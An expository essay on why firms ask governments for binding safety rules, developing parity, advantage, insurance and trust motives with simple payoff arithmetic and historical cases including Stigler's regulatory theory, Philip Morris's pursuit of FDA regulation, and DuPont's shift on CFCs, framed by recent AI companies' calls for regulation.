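# Industries That Asked for Binding Safety Rules, and Whether Their Reasons Apply to AI

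## Why a firm would ask to be bound by a rule

Companies usually oppose proposed safety regulation, or at least ask for more time. But American meatpackers, toy makers, carmakers, chemical companies and cryptocurrency exchanges have each, at some point, asked government to impose a standard on their own trade, and American exporters pressed for a treaty against bribery. AI companies have recently made similar requests. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), a paper on competition in AI, cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who worried that other developers would not match his company's safety standards and wanted regulation to impose them. How much weight a legislator should give such a request depends on what the firm stands to gain, and the possible gains vary a good deal.

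*Unilateral care* is safety work that one firm does while its rivals don't have to match it, such as a toy maker paying for laboratory tests that no law requires. *Free-riding* means benefiting from the reputation or safety that others pay for without contributing. If shoppers think of toys in general as safe, a toy maker that skips the tests still benefits from the tests its rivals pay for. A *binding rule* is a standard set by law or treaty and backed by penalties. Pledges don't count, and neither does a *voluntary code*, which an industry writes for itself and no law enforces.

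Markets give firms some incentive to make their products safe. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) summarises the standard economics. Buyers who can judge how safe a product is will avoid a dangerous one or pay less for it, and a firm that expects to deal with the same customers for years has a reputation to protect. These incentives stop working when buyers cannot tell safe products from dangerous ones, and they work badly when the harm falls on people who never bought the product. The paper gives the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens for a brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners.

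### Three firms and a cost that buyers cannot see

Suppose three firms share a market, and each sells 100 units at a profit of 4 per unit. Taking care costs 1 per unit, and buyers cannot tell a careful product from a careless one. A firm that takes care alone has to absorb the cost, because it would lose customers to the other two if it raised its price. Now suppose a law requires all three to take care. All their costs rise, so they each raise their price by 1, and sales fall by 5 percent.

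| Situation | Units × margin | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| All three firms careless | 100 × 4 | 400 each |
| One careful firm, absorbing the cost | 100 × 3 | 300 |
| Its two careless rivals | 100 × 4 | 400 each |
| Binding rule on all three | 95 × 4 | 380 each |

The careful firm gains 80 from the rule, and would still gain if sales fell by less than a quarter. But it would do better still if no firm took precautions. If it could drop its own, it would go back to 400 and have no reason to lobby. So the *parity motive*, which is support for a rule because it makes rivals bear a cost the firm already bears, applies only to a firm that cannot or will not go back to being careless. A court order, a foreign law, a promise to its staff, or its owners' convictions might keep it careful.

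Some scholars see this motive in American social insurance. *The “Problem of Preferences”* (Broockman 2012) reviews political scientist Peter Swenson's argument that large employers who already provided pensions and other benefits wanted the state to take over the burden so that they could compete with smaller firms that provided none. It also reviews the work of Colin Gordon, who reads the Social Security Act of 1935 as largely an attempt by business to even out such differences. A pension is an example of care that is hard to take back once workers are counting on it. Scholars still dispute whether these employers wanted the Act.

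The two careless rivals each lose 20 under the rule. They can outvote the careful firm in a trade association, although the careful firm has four times as much at stake as either of them and may lobby harder. A parity supporter is therefore likely to break with its trade association, at least until careful firms make up most of the membership.

If the price did not change, the rule would leave the careful firm no better off, with its old margin of 3. *Pass-through* is the share of a cost increase that a seller can recover from its customers. The parity motive applies only if pass-through is larger when every firm bears the cost than when one firm bears it alone.

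In *Identifying the Firm-Specific Cost Pass-Through Rate*, Ashenfelter, Ashmore and colleagues (1998) measured how much Staples, an American chain of office-supply stores, changed its prices when only its own costs changed. They compared its prices with its own costs and those of its rival Office Depot, to separate cost changes specific to Staples from those that affected the whole trade. When Staples' own costs changed by 1 percent, its prices changed by only 0.15 percent. The estimate came from litigation in which the Federal Trade Commission was trying to stop the two chains from merging and had an interest in a low figure. The companies claimed that they had passed on two-thirds of their cost reductions, but the judge rejected that claim and relied on the 15 percent estimate.

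Under perfect competition, a firm can't pass on any of a cost that it alone bears, but prices usually rise when all sellers bear the cost. In most of the excise tax studies that Ashenfelter and colleagues list, prices rose by slightly more than the tax. Exchange-rate studies most often put pass-through in the United States at 60 to 70 percent, though they are a rougher comparison because not every seller imports. The price rise of 1 in the three-firm example is therefore within the range of these estimates, but toward the favourable end. If pass-through were 65 percent and sales fell in proportion, each firm would earn about 353, still well above 300. The *Cost Pass Through Report* explains that in a competitive market, sellers pass on less of an industry-wide cost when demand is more elastic. A firm therefore has less to gain from a rule if its customers can easily do without the product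 or switch to an unregulated substitute.

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with a *Newsweek* report on professional hockey players who didn't wear helmets. One player called this foolish, said he did it "because the other guys don't", and added that nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. After a stick injured the head of his Boston teammate Teddy Green, Don Awrey announced that he would wear a helmet whatever anyone thought, but Schelling noted that viewers of Boston's Channel 38 knew he did not wear one.

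The player in *Newsweek* expected to be better off under the rule than in a league where nobody wore a helmet. The three firms would be worse off under their rule, because their payoffs fall from 400 to 380 if all of them take care. Schelling asked how large a group must be in such situations before its members gain by restraining themselves, even though everyone outside the group carries on as before. For hockey players, it might have to be the whole league. For the firms, even a group of all three is not enough, so they would not ask for the rule however much they trusted one another. Before any of them would ask, either one firm must be unable to stop taking care or the payoffs must change.

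### Other reasons to want the same rule

Suppose one firm can take care for 0.5 a unit, another needs 1.5, and the price still rises by 1. Under the rule, the first firm makes 4.5 on each of 95 units, or 427.5, while the second makes 3.5 on each, or 332.5. The first firm now prefers the rule even to every firm being careless, so it will want the rule whether or not it has been careful before. This is the *advantage motive*, where a firm supports a rule because it costs rivals more than it costs the firm, or because it opens a market that the firm will lead. Economists call the first version raising rivals' costs. The best-known possible example of the second is DuPont, which made both CFCs (gases that damage the ozone layer) and substitutes for them.

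A large firm can have an advantage motive for wanting a rule even if it is no better at safety than its rivals. Compliance often involves large fixed costs, as *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* points out, and big companies can usually afford them more easily. A testing programme that costs 100 a year adds 1 to the cost of each unit for a firm that sells 100 units a year. For an entrant that sells 10, it adds 10 per unit, which would ruin the entrant in this market.

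Now suppose that costs are equal again and the firms are careless, but they think there is an even chance that the legislature will pass a harsher law, which would leave each of them with 250. Waiting is then worth 325 to each firm, halfway between 250 and the 400 it would have without the law. Each firm would prefer a mild rule that left it with 380 and prevented the harsher law, even if the chance of the harsher law were only one in seven. This is the *insurance motive*: a firm supports a mild or uniform rule to avoid a harsher or more fragmented one, and may campaign for the mild rule even if it dislikes it.

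Employers' support for accident compensation in the early twentieth century fits this pattern, and the threat was the existing law. Injured workers could sue, and Hacker and Pierson (2002), in *Business Power and Social Policy*, describe firms that found the lawsuits expensive and unpredictable. They quote the historian James Weinstein, who wrote that 95 percent of the 25,000 employers sent questionnaires by the National Association of Manufacturers in 1910 favoured automatic compensation. States passed such laws rapidly from that year on. Hacker and Pierson judge that none of the resulting schemes would have threatened the profits of local businesses, even if neighbouring states had done nothing.

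Supporting a mild rule as insurance against a harsher one can fail. By 1960, opponents of Medicare, the proposed US federal health insurance for the elderly, could see that some version of it would eventually pass. Broockman recounts how the American Medical Association and business groups backed a smaller programme, run by the states for the poor, hoping to head off the larger one. Congress enacted the smaller programme that year but still enacted Medicare in 1965. In the three-firm example, a mild rule that left the chance of the harsher law at one half would be worth 315, slightly less than doing nothing. The rule has to reduce that chance to about 42 percent to be worth having, so a firm with an insurance motive should care a great deal about whether the mild rule will actually prevent the harsher one.

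In the last variation, buyers learn that a firm in the industry has sold them something dangerous. They cannot tell which one, so they halve their purchases from every firm, and each now sells 50 units and earns 200. If a rule brings sales back to 90 units, and the price again rises by 1 to cover the cost of care, each earns 360. That is less than the 400 each earned before, but without the rule each would earn only 200. Such a firm has a *trust motive*: it supports the rule because buyers have stopped trusting the whole industry and only an outside guarantee will bring them back.

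Here the firms do face the hockey players' problem, in a severe form. If only two of the three take care, buyers still can't tell whose product is safe, so the two careful firms sell 50 units at a margin of 3 and earn 150. Nobody gains until all three take part. An informal agreement would not hold either, because once customers have returned, a firm that secretly stops taking care makes 5 on each of 90 units, or 450, for as long as the secret lasts. All three firms can therefore want the same standard and still have good reason to doubt one another's promises to keep it.

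None of these calculations includes the people hurt by carelessness, so even unanimous support or opposition from an industry doesn't show how much a rule would benefit the public.

### Telling the motives apart

Firms describe their positions in much the same words whatever their motives, and few admit that they hope to burden a competitor or forestall something worse. Hacker and Pierson distinguish a genuine preference from a strategic one, which reflects the best outcome a group thinks it can get in the circumstances. If an employer backs the milder of two bills, we can tell that it prefers that bill to the other, but not whether it would have wanted either if the status quo had not been under threat. The distinction matters most for the insurance motive, since a firm that supports a rule only because of a threat will withdraw its support when the threat recedes.

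The date on which a firm began to support a rule is often the most useful evidence of its motive. In February 1965 a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote that industry could strongly support the voluntary insurance plan that later became part of Medicare. The Democratic landslide of November 1964 had already made some kind of Medicare law nearly certain, and Broockman, who studied the papers of the business groups and of the congressmen they dealt with, concludes that the association never truly favoured the programme, despite the letter. Support that appears when a bill is already likely to pass suggests the insurance motive. A firm that wants parity should speak up earlier, once it has taken on the cost and seen its rivals decline to follow. Support driven by advantage should come shortly after a new technique or substitute product appears, and support driven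 by trust should come after a collapse in sales.

Firms' statements after a law has passed are weak evidence of any of this. As Hacker and Pierson point out, companies may have given up on repeal, or won changes during implementation that made the law easier to live with. The firms that the law hurt most may have closed, leaving an industry more content with the law.

The clauses a firm fought over can also suggest its motive. A firm that wants parity will have little objection to strictness up to the level it already meets, and will focus on making sure the rule covers imports, small producers and anyone else who might escape it. A firm that wants an advantage will push for a standard that keeps its own costs low and raises its competitors', or try to write its own method into the text. A firm that wants insurance will try to weaken the duties and rule out any further law on the subject.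 A firm that wants its customers back will care about the parts customers can see, such as an inspector's stamp.

An exemption is worth a lot to the firm that gets it. If the law in the example excused one firm from taking care and the price still rose by 1, that firm would earn 475 while the others earned 380. A firm that supports a rule because it wants parity cannot easily accept such an exemption for a rival. A firm that asks to exempt its own existing plants or products, while newcomers bear the full duties, is more plausibly seeking an advantage. Legislators also exempt small businesses for their own reasons, so it matters who requested the exemption.

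The same arithmetic applies to enforcement. A firm that secretly ignores the rule saves 1 on each of its 95 units. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed 950, two and a half years' profit, before complying is more profitable. Britain's Factory Act of 1833, which limited children's working hours, provided four inspectors for some 4,000 mills, and mill owners widely evaded it, according to the UK Parliament's account. A firm that wants a rule for parity or trust needs its competitors to comply, so it should be willing to see inspectors properly funded, perhaps even through a levy on the industry if its rivals pay as well. A firm that wants a rule as insurance doesn't need its competitors to comply, and a law that exists mainly on paper may suit it better than one with a budget. Finding out who paid for enforcement and who resisted paying may therefore help show why a firm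 asked for the rule.

The remaining test is to compare what a firm tells the public with what its lobbyists ask for in private. Broockman recommends tracing a group's stated position across different times and audiences, reasoning that a sincere preference should stay the same. Swenson, defending the view that employers often did want the welfare state, points to clear expressions of support in private letters and meetings, where employers had less reason to pretend. The test is a good one, but it isn't conclusive, because firms may also hide their support. A firm that would accept a bill as it stands may do so in the hope of winning one more concession, so a hostile letter to a committee needs to be checked against its date and addressee just as a friendly speech does.

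## Rules that cost rivals more, and the alliances that pass them

Economists who distrust industry support for regulation usually suspect the advantage motive, and many of them start from George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which "is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Unlike a firm, the state can coerce people, so an industry with enough political strength will try to use that power. Stigler listed four things it might ask for: a cash subsidy, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and help in fixing prices. A safety standard can keep out new rivals or substitutes without looking like a favour to the industry.

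Stigler explained that industries seldom ask the government for cash because new firms would enter to claim a share of it. His example was the American quotas on oil imports, which cost the public $5 billion or more a year. The refiners would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash if no new refiners had entered the business to share it.

Voters could refuse such schemes, but Stigler thought they rarely would, because each scheme costs a single voter little and takes effort to learn about. A legislator who turns down ten large industries, however, gives all ten a reason to back an opponent.

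Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking short-haul freight away from the railroads. If interests shaped the limits, states should have allowed heavier loads where there were many farm trucks, and where the average rail haul was long, because trucks threatened the railroads less there. He also included the share of roads with a good surface, since heavy trucks damage poor roads. For four-wheel trucks, all three factors had the effects he expected and together explained half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks, they explained about a quarter, and road quality was not statistically significant. The clearest sign of railroad influence came from Texas and Louisiana, where a truck could carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed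 with the trains.

The railroads evidently had some influence, but the farmers and the state of the roads mattered too, which makes "primarily" hard to defend. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in the online magazine ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's five core weaknesses. Stigler also didn't think that the biggest firms always win. Politicians care about votes, so small firms have more influence over a law than over a market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest could import only 3.8 percent.

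*Regulatory capture* is the shaping of a rule or an agency to serve the firms it governs. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler never used the phrase in his article, although readers now associate it with him. Critics have accused the large meatpackers that backed federal inspection in 1906 of regulatory capture, and critics today accuse AI developers of it.

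### Making competitors' products dearer

Stigler wrote mainly about what a whole industry can gain. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) deals with a firm that wants to get ahead of others in its own market. Such firms were traditionally suspected of predatory pricing, an expensive plan that involves selling cheaply until rivals close. If one of the three firms in the earlier example cuts its price by 2 and the others match the cut, sales stay where they were and the firm earns 200 a year instead of 400. It recovers the loss only if its rivals close and nobody replaces them.

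A firm that raises its rivals' costs can gain straight away, whether or not they ever close, because higher costs give them reason to sell less and charge more. The strategy can work even if it raises the firm's own costs, as it did for the firm that could take care for 0.5 a unit. If a firm's sales fall from 100 units to 95, it needs a margin of about 4.21 instead of 4 to keep earning 400, so it gains if the increase in price exceeds the increase in its own unit cost by more than about 0.21. A firm may therefore ask for a rule that costs it a good deal of money.

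Sam Peltzman, an economist who extended Stigler's theory, points to safety rules that burden small firms most, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). His examples are the American requirement that drug companies prove a new drug safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer but led many smaller banks to leave the business. He argues that rules like these can weaken competition even if they do more good than harm.

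### The preacher and the smuggler

Politicians can't easily defend a bill by saying that it will burden small companies. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains where the public justification comes from. Bruce Yandle wrote the article while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In 1976 he had joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He found that many already knew it, and that some people in the regulated industries feared the council would succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

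His theory is named after the supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, favoured them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. Regulators were also content, because a law that closes every bar is easy to administer.

Bootleggers and Baptists need each other because the Baptists give politicians a moral reason they can cite for a law, while the bootleggers help pay for campaigns. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the Baptists also watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to. He argued that social regulation lasts when both groups want it. They don't have to want quite the same thing, however. Bootleggers care most about a law's details, because a ban on drinking on Sundays might please the Baptists but would leave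 the bootleggers without customers.

Yandle's best example is a requirement in the 1977 Clean Air Act that every new coal-fired power plant install scrubbers, expensive devices for removing sulphur from smoke. If the law had only limited emissions, a plant could have complied by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. Instead, it had to buy a scrubber whichever coal it burned, so it had less reason to avoid high-sulphur coal from the east. Eastern coal interests celebrated the law, and so did most environmental groups. Yandle expects a firm with a patent on a device to prefer this kind of law too.

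### Cotton dust and the stock market

In 1978 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) tightened its limit on cotton dust, which causes lung disease in textile workers. The manufacturers' trade association challenged the limit in court and lost at the Supreme Court in 1981. The lawsuit suggests the industry expected the rule to hurt it, but Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that a rule of this kind can raise prices by reducing output. Producers with low compliance costs may then gain from the rule and share an interest in it with the people the pollution harms.

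Maloney and McCormick looked for such gains in share prices. In this type of study, an economist picks the dates when investors learned important news about a rule, such as a proposal or a court judgment. The economist then estimates how a company's shares would have moved with the rest of the market on those dates, and treats the difference between the actual and estimated movements as the value investors put on the news. Maloney and McCormick studied the cotton dust limit and an environmental rule against significant deterioration of air quality. They found that the cotton dust limit gave larger firms an advantage.

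*The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) also examined share prices around the main events and found no such advantage. No single event had a statistically significant effect on textile firms' share prices. Taken together, the price changes suggested that investors expected the rule either to harm the industry or to make no difference to it.

This result fits the lawsuit better, though a trade association may sue against the wishes of its largest members. Share prices are also an imprecise measure of the rule's effects. OSHA spent years developing the rule, so investors may have absorbed much of the news before the dates the economists chose. Under the theory, the smallest mills should lose most, but small family businesses seldom have publicly traded shares, so a study of share prices would miss most of them. Because the two studies conflict,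 the cotton dust case gives the theory little support.

A broader study, Bartel and Thomas's *Predation through Regulation* (1985; published in a journal in 1987), more clearly supported the idea that firms can gain from rules that cost their rivals more. It examined how OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency affected wages and profits, separating the direct cost of complying with a rule from the indirect effect of the rule burdening some firms more than others. For many firms, the indirect effect offset part of the direct cost. Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionised firms in the northern "Frostbelt" were gaining wealth at the expense of small, non-union firms in the southern "Sunbelt".

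*How Large and Small Plants Fare Under Environmental Regulation* points out that large plants may comply more efficiently, but small ones may benefit if inspectors visit them less often and look less carefully. A large firm that wants an advantage therefore has a reason to press for inspections of small firms. A finding about who gained from a set of rules doesn't show who lobbied for them, or why.

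### Philip Morris asks for a regulator

The evidence of motive is much better for tobacco, because a 1998 legal settlement between the companies and 46 states led to the release of internal documents. McDaniel and Malone (2005), in *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, searched the documents of the world's largest tobacco company and found over 18,000, about 3,000 of them relevant.

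In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that authority. Soon afterwards, Philip Morris began urging Congress to grant it.

Philip Morris told the public that regulation would make its business more predictable. It had tested explanations on 12 focus groups, which found business reasons more plausible than moral ones. In March 2001 Steve Parrish, the senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board that regulation was part of a plan to make people see Philip Morris as a normal, legitimate corporation. In a company poll that month, the share of adults with an unfavourable view of Philip Morris fell from 50 to 35 percent once they knew that it supported FDA regulation. The company also considered some regulation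 inevitable, and expected milder terms from the Republican Congress of 2001 than from a later Democratic one. Neither motive, improving its reputation or insuring against stricter rules, depends on raising rivals' costs.

But Philip Morris was particular about the details. It wanted text-only warnings that covered 25 percent of the pack, and it didn't want the FDA to be able to eliminate nicotine or make cigarettes taste unappealing. It also insisted on keeping the *preemption* clause of a 1965 law, under which federal law displaced state law. The clause stopped states from requiring their own warning labels, and courts had read it as blocking some lawsuits against the industry. When the company's chief lobbyist, John Scruggs, learned that a draft Senate bill would repeal the clause, he told the senator's staff that Philip Morris "would do everything in our power to kill this bill".

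Philip Morris also needed public health advocates as its Baptists. Scruggs recommended negotiating with Senator Edward Kennedy, whose staff had reportedly said he could win public health groups' acceptance. Another company plan, Project Sunrise, aimed to exploit disagreements among tobacco-control campaigners by working with some of them. McDaniel and Malone show that the company also tried to hide how much it favoured particular bills. Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company had "significant problems" with a House bill and did not back it. Yet its public relations firm appears to have drafted talking points for the bill's sponsor and a letter asking his colleagues to support it.

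Rival manufacturers said that FDA regulation would freeze market shares. That would suit Philip Morris, whose Marlboro was already the leading brand. The worry is reasonable for any law that restricts advertising, because small brands then have fewer ways to win over smokers. But the reasons Parrish gave the board concerned legitimacy and the threat of a harsher law. A memo quoted in SourceWatch's wiki article *Campaign to Achieve FDA Regulation of Tobacco* describes a different benefit at competitors' expense. Its author expected them to oppose regulation, which would let Philip Morris stand out as "a good corporate citizen".

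Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in 2009, and Philip Morris got part of what it wanted. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (2009), a critique of the law, objected that it preempted state and local rules on product standards and labelling. The law also made the FDA consider whether a regulation was technically achievable and whether it would create demand for contraband. According to the critique, these requirements would give companies grounds for years of lawsuits. But the law also required picture warnings on half of the front and back of every pack, and Philip Morris had opposed both the pictures and the size. According to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*, cigarette companies sued, an appeals court struck down the first set of pictures in 2012, and litigation was still delaying a second set in December 2022.

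### When a firm profits from a rule

If the sceptics are right, proposed rules should split an industry, with the firms that can comply cheaply in favour. Those firms should turn against a bill when its wording changes, and they should leave most of the public argument to campaigners with a moral case. The tobacco industry fits the first two predictions but only partly fits the third. Philip Morris hid its support for particular bills but advertised its support for regulation in general, which improved its image.

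The theory is too easy to apply in reverse, by finding who gained from a rule and concluding that they were behind it. Almost any rule leaves some firm better off than its competitors. Yandle cites the protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s, which closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging and raised the price of lumber. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company with its own land, had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres, and its quarterly profit rose by 81 percent to $86.6 million. The company employed biologists to search for owl habitat on land it didn't own, so it may well have known that it would benefit from the restrictions. But the restrictions came from courts and regulators, and Weyerhaeuser would have profited from them even if it had fought them. DuPont's sales of CFC substitutes raise the same difficulty.

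Stigler's theory is hard to refute for a related reason. He accepted that some regulations plainly burden the industries they govern, but said his theory could explain those too. To do more than describe the outcome, the theory has to predict which industries will get the rules they want. Stigler attempted this with the licensing of 11 occupations, from barbers to physicians. He expected states to license an occupation earlier if it was large and concentrated in cities, because its members would have more votes and be easier to organise. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he conceded that the results were "not robust", though he thought crude data might be to blame.

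A rule may be good even if a firm supports it for profit. When careless producers leave a market because they can't afford to take care, the remaining firms may earn more and the public is safer. But it matters where the profit comes from. UCSF's *Study Shows Philip Morris Pursued Tobacco Regulation to Enhance Its Image* (2005) reports that the company's own research found 63 percent of the public thought FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe. A company that sells more cigarettes because of that belief is profiting from a failure of the rule. Ruth Malone, one of the two researchers who studied the company's documents, advised caution about any FDA bill that the largest tobacco company found palatable.

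## A market that only a ban could create: DuPont and CFCs

DuPont, an American chemical company and the world's largest maker of CFCs, opposed limits on them for twelve years. In September 1986 it supported an international limit, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. By then its managers expected to earn more from substitutes than they had from CFCs, but customers would buy the substitutes only if governments restricted CFCs. It is harder to establish whether the prospect of this market changed the company's mind.

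### A pledge, and a market lost to Europe

CFCs don't burn, are barely toxic and were cheap to make. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, blow foam, clean electronic parts and push the contents out of spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study written with the help of DuPont officials, reports that DuPont had more than half of American CFC production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's.

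In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine turns ozone into oxygen and survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops. The ozone loss was still a prediction, since nobody had yet observed any from CFCs.

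In 1972 DuPont invited other manufacturers to study the effects of CFCs on plants and animals, and 19 companies set up a research programme that eventually spent at least $20 million. The industry became much less open-minded once the science threatened its sales, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who worked on the phase-out. One trade magazine reportedly suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents.

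DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for more research. A spokesman estimated that industries relying on CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people. On 30 June 1975 the company also promised readers of the *New York Times* that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". A hostile Greenpeace case study, *Du Pont*, notes that about two weeks later a trade magazine quoted DuPont's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". DuPont didn't specify in the pledge how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it, so it could keep its word and keep producing CFCs for as long as it found the science unconvincing.

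DuPont's customers began dropping CFCs before the government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs in its spray cans. Other companies followed, and DuPont stood to lose as much as a quarter of its CFC business. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs in "non-essential" aerosols.

Rowlands, in *International Regime Formation*, explains that the ban went no further than spray cans because their makers had other propellants, while refrigerator makers had no replacement for CFCs. The ban cost the country very little because hydrocarbons, the main alternative propellants, were cheaper than CFCs. They saved the American economy $165 million in 1983 alone.

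The American ban on CFCs in aerosols hurt the companies that made the chemicals. Sweden, Norway and Canada adopted similar bans, but the main European producing countries did not, so Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI) in Britain and Atochem in France went on selling CFCs for aerosols. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. They were left with more factories than they needed, and for over a decade CFC prices rose no faster than inflation.

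The law probably didn't cause all of that loss. Andersen and colleagues report that almost every American company had given up CFC aerosols before the ban, after Johnson Wax and a few other brands advertised against them. But DuPont's managers had watched their home market shrink while foreign rivals kept theirs, and they believed activists had distorted the facts. When new CFC limits came up for discussion, they had a strong reason to want them to apply in Europe too.

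### Substitutes that nobody would buy

In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to extend the controls to other uses and eventually to ban CFCs. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to oppose the plan. Hardly any lobbying was needed, because the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of eventual ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent in 1982 and 1983, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further regulation.

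DuPont then stopped paying for research on substitutes. It had spent about $70 million on this research in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, although published figures vary widely. Its chemists had found several candidates, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

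In 1987 CFCs cost between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram, and the industry expected substitutes for the two most common types to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. Suppose a $500 refrigerator contains half a kilogram of CFCs, worth about 75 cents. At ten times the price, the substitute would cost $7.50, which adds a little over 1 percent to the price of the refrigerator. If every manufacturer had to switch, few customers would notice. But while CFCs were legal, a manufacturer that switched alone would spend an extra $6.75 on each refrigerator to protect an ozone layer that everyone shared, and no sensible purchasing manager would do that.

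The same prices looked attractive to a chemical company. CFCs had become a bulk commodity, and DuPont had to offer its large customers steep discounts. If it made a profit of 3 percent on CFCs at $1.50 a kilogram, it would earn $4.50 on 100 kilograms. If it sold half as much of a substitute at five times the price, with a profit of 10 percent, it would earn $37.50. These margins are invented, but DuPont did expect to sell less and earn more. Experts advising the EPA estimated in 1987 that the new chemicals would cost only 3 to 5 times as much as CFCs to produce, which would have left room for a good margin at the prices the industry was forecasting. But the cost and price forecasts came from different people, and one side may simply have been more pessimistic about costs.

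The market for substitutes would also have less competition. Each substitute required difficult chemical engineering and an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Fewer than half a dozen major producers could expect to develop them, and they planned to specialise in different compounds. Maxwell and Briscoe say the main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries, which could make CFCs but not their replacements. The CFC case is similar in this way to the safety rules that burden small firms most, except that DuPont's advantage came from its laboratories and capital rather than from cheaper compliance.

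The business lacked customers, and only governments could supply them. Even a freeze on CFC production would help, because a company designing air conditioners for the next twenty years would not choose a coolant that might run short. It would move towards the substitutes long before CFCs disappeared. In the meantime, a freeze would also have kept up the price of CFCs, which were performing poorly as a product.

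### Why DuPont wanted a treaty

In 1985 British scientists reported that a large share of the ozone over Antarctica was vanishing every spring. No model had predicted this "ozone hole", and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine from CFCs was the cause. Environmental groups called for immediate cuts, and the head of the EPA said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere.

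By 1986, CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the sales lost in aerosols. In June of that year two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, modelled what would happen if production kept growing by several percent a year. Almost every scenario ended in a significant loss of ozone. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior management agreed. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont waited for the Alliance to announce its change of position, then publicly supported international limits in September 1986.

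An American law would have repeated the experience of the 1970s, when DuPont cut production while ICI and Atochem took its overseas customers. A treaty would bind those competitors too, and was likely to be milder. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate cut of 85 percent would stop chlorine from accumulating, and the agency soon joined environmental groups in pushing for a complete phase-out within ten years. DuPont wanted 20 or 30 years. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Commission signed in September 1987, required its signatories to halve production of five CFCs by around the end of the century. DuPont supported it once American officials had assured the company that no clause would favour European producers.

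DuPont had three reasons to prefer the treaty to an American law, and they are hard to separate. It wanted parity with foreign rivals, it wanted to avoid stricter rules, and it needed a world market for CFC substitutes. If it had wanted only parity, a European ban on CFC aerosols like America's might have satisfied it. But that ban would have given refrigerator makers no reason to buy substitutes.

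European producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough with substitutes and wanted a treaty that would give it the market. They accepted limits on CFCs only if output could still grow a little, and Atochem opposed the Protocol until the negotiations ended. They seem to have been wrong about the breakthrough. DuPont had made limited progress before it dropped its research, which it resumed only in 1986. Its spending rose to over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, after governments had signed the treaty. In 1989 DuPont expected to start commercial production of HFC-134a, the leading new refrigerant, only several months before ICI did. The Europeans had as much to gain from a market in substitutes as DuPont did, which is one reason they eventually accepted the treaty.

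According to Andersen and colleagues, European aerosol companies claimed to have no alternative to CFCs, even though the spray cans they exported to the United States had contained no CFCs since the American ban.

### Twenty days in March 1988

Three senators asked whether DuPont would now honour its 1975 promise. Heckert, by then chairman, replied on 4 March 1988 that the company stood by it, but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists working with NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already declined by 1.7 to 3 percent year-round and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed recommended that DuPont cut production, and on 24 March the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely.

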